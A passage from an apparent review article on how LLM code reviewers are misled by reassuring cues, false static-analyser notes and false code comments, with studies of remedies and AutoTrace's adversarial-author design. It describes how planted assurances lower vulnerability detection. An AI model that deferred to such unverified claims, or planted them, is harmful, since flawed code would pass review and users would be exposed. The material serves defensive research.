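The reassuring cues are the important ones from that point of view, and several led the models to miss flaws they had otherwise reported. Stressing the benefit of recognising safe code lowered the hit rate by 25.4 points on average compared with the neutral prompt, while stressing the harm from a breach barely changed it. The security engineer's name lowered the hit rate by 7 to 17 points for four of the models, whereas the junior developer's name raised it by 7 points at most. An explicit "safe" verdict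 lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's hit rate by about 12 points, but a milder statement that the code had passed its checks lowered it by only 2.

Not every model deferred. GPT-5.2 flagged less code after an earlier "vulnerable" verdict and almost the same amount after an earlier "safe" one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged more code whenever the prompt named an author, whether senior or junior.

### False notes from a static analyser

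A job title gives a reviewer nothing to check, but a note that line 12 rejects negative numbers does. In October 2026 Liu and Gao, in *Trusting the Tool*, reported how models treat notes of this kind. They wrote an analyser for C and C++ that lists a function's risky operations. For each operation it states which conditions hold there and what the function fails to guarantee. They then falsified some of the notes in two ways:

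- A **false assurance** accompanied a flawed function and claimed that the missing check was present, usually citing a line.
- A **false alarm** accompanied a repaired function and claimed that a check was missing when it was there.

A careful reader could refute either kind of false note from the function alone. Each kind was compared with true notes about the same operations, so only the truth of the notes differed. The study covered 916 pairs of functions and eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. It included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Most configurations ran without extended reasoning.

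False assurances lowered the detection rate of deepseek-chat, the model that Liu and Gao studied most closely, from 75% to 64%. Among seven models added later, the rate fell by 19 points each for GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, and by 13 and 14 points for two versions of Qwen3.7. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. With them, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions, up from 67%, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

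To compare the two directions, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

$$A = \big[P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})\big] - \big[P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes})\big]$$

The first bracket uses flawed functions and the second uses repaired ones. A model that followed both kinds of note equally would have $A = 0$. For the seven later models, the first bracket averaged 0.11 and the second −0.06. The mean asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Liu and Gao had specified this test before running those models. Six of the seven showed the asymmetry. The exception, Kimi-K2.6, flagged so much code that neither kind of note affected it.

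A general change in willingness to flag can't explain this result, since it would affect both directions alike. The models' answers suggest instead that they often didn't check the assurances. By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Yet when a separate prompt asked it to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false claims in the alarms and 76% of those in the assurances, so it could usually spot a false assurance.

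The model refuted every false claim about a function in 48 of 57 cases when the claims were alarms and 36 of 57 when they were assurances. Part of this gap may still come from difficulty, because a reader can refute an alarm by finding one check but has to rule out every possible check to refute an assurance. The prompt also described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, so a model that accepted the notes was partly following the prompt. But this can't explain the gap, since the same description covered the alarms.

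The models were therefore least careful with the claims that an attacker would most like them to believe. The honest notes helped little. Showing deepseek-chat all of them improved its accuracy by only 2 points over showing it none.

### A study in which false comments had no clear effect

Thornton (2026) reported a more reassuring result in February in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*. He wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known flaw, and added comments that falsely claimed the code was safe. Without the comments, five commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 89% to 96% of the flaws, and three open models found 53% to 72%. Adding the false comments changed the miss rates by −5 to +4 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant.

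Llama 3.3 took part in both this study and the June one. An earlier "safe" verdict lowered its hit rate from 52% to 28% in the June study, but Thornton's comments lowered it only from 72% to 71%. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap:

- **The flaws were easier to see.** Thornton's programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, and conventional static analysers could detect every flaw. Shahriar and colleagues also found that cues had less effect on flaws with a recognisable pattern. Author names moved the hit rate by 8.6 points on average for those, and by 17.0 for flaws that require following the program's state.
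- **The claims came from a different source.** Thornton put them in comments, which anyone who edits the code can write. The June study put them in the request itself, where a model has more reason to trust them.
- **The task was different.** Thornton asked the models to identify vulnerabilities, which already suggests that there are some. The June study asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable.
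- **The comments were fixed.** Thornton did not adapt them to any model, and he warns that a real adversary could.

The study could also have missed a small effect. If the comments had caused five new misses in 100 programs and no new detections, a split that uneven would occur by chance with probability $2 \cdot (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Because every program was flawed, Thornton could not measure false alarms, so the results can't separate the ability to tell flawed programs from sound ones from a general readiness to flag.

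His finding is good evidence that a plain false comment won't hide an obvious flaw from a capable model. It is much weaker evidence that a comment won't hide a missing ownership check, where the code looks normal and the comment refers to a gateway the reviewer can't see.

### Checking the claims apart from the code

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to trust what it reads, but this has worked unevenly. In Thornton's study, 14 flaws were missed only when the false comments were present, and a warning to treat all comments as untrusted cut that number to 4. In a further test by Shahriar and colleagues, instructions to judge only the code clearly helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with them.

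Liu and Gao had a more instructive failure. They relabelled each assurance as a claim for the model to verify, which worked very well on the functions they had used to choose the method and much less well on new ones. They then tried a separate step. One call to the model checks every note against the code, and a second call reviews the function with the confirmed notes and a list of the refuted ones. These are the detection rates on flawed functions with false assurances:

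| Method | Model | Functions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | deepseek-chat | 83, also used to choose the method | 64% | 82% |
| Relabelling | deepseek-chat | 66 new ones | 38% | 45% |
| Separate check | deepseek-chat | 141 new ones | 54% | 66% |
| Separate check | qwen-plus | 141 new ones | 78% | 84% |

Only the third row is strong evidence for a remedy, because Liu and Gao chose the method and the test in advance and the gain was statistically significant ($p = 0.002$). Accuracy did not fall when the notes were true. The gain for qwen-plus could be due to chance. The separate check also doubles the number of calls to the model.

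Another option is to keep the claims away from the reviewer. Liu and Gao cite a July 2026 study by Wu and Nita-Rotaru, who found that isolating code from unverifiable comments protected vulnerability detectors better than instructing them to distrust the comments. This fits the mixed record of instructions, since a claim can't influence a model that never receives it.

Hiding true claims can make a review less accurate. If the gateway does check who owns each invoice, a reviewer who never sees the comment saying so may report a flaw that doesn't exist. Liu and Gao found that removing every assurance lowered detection by 10 points when the assurances were true and did not help when they were false. Listing the refuted claims also worked better in their development tests than silently dropping them. Shahriar and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, hiding the author's description while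 the model judges security, then showing it when the model judges whether the code does what the author intended.

Thornton advises against removing comments, saying it harms weaker models, but his evidence is thin. DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when he removed the false comments. That difference was not statistically significant, and 89% was also its rate on uncommented code. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did slightly better without the false comments.

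### AutoTrace and the untrusted repository author

Zibaeirad and colleagues build distrust of unverified claims into the scaffold of AutoTrace, a system published in July 2026. They treat the repository's author as an adversary who controls the code, comments, names, file layout and proposed changes, and may write any of them to mislead a language model. The adversary can't alter the program-analysis software or the rules that decide what AutoTrace reports. They also treat the language model as untrusted, because it reads text that the adversary wrote.

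AutoTrace starts from a known repair and looks for the statement where the original flaw did its damage. The two can be far apart. In the font library FreeType, one repair added a check on a value, but the unsafe read was three function calls away in another file. The search goes as follows:

1. A language model reads the repair and lists the variables that it protects.
2. Analysis software builds a graph of how data and control move through the relevant code.
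3. The model follows a variable from function to function and proposes statements where it could cause harm.
4. Fixed rules test each proposal against the graph. A language model may then reject proposals that passed, but it can't rescue one that failed.

For a proposed statement $s$, the rule for reporting is

$$\mathrm{report}(s) = \mathrm{path}(s) \wedge \mathrm{context}(s) \wedge \mathrm{accept}(s)$$

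The first condition requires a path in the graph from the protected variable to $s$, or a loop or condition through which the variable controls $s$. The second requires a consistent chain of function calls back to the repair. Only the third depends on the language model's judgement. In the evaluation, the model accepted 356 of the 360 unclear proposals that reached it, so the fixed rules did most of the filtering. Memory leaks are an exception because a leak is a missing action and leaves no path to find, so AutoTrace relies on the model's verdict.

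With Gemini 3 Flash as the language model, AutoTrace found the correct statement for 75.0% of 744 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, compared with 69.8% for VulTrigger, an earlier system without language models. The median run took 42 minutes. The vulnerabilities and repositories were ordinary, so these figures measure accuracy and not resistance to a hostile author. The argument that AutoTrace would resist one is based on its design.

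That design protects against unsupported findings, but not against missed vulnerabilities. A misleading comment can't create a path in the graph, so it can't put a false finding into the report by itself (leaks aside). It could still lead the model to skip the function that contains the dangerous statement, and the rules test only statements that have been proposed. Zibaeirad and colleagues acknowledge that a successful manipulation could leave a candidate unexplored. AutoTrace reported nothing for 141 of the 744 vulnerabilities, mainly because the analysis ran out of time. Its users know that a flaw existed because they supplied the repair, but reviewers of new code don't have that information.
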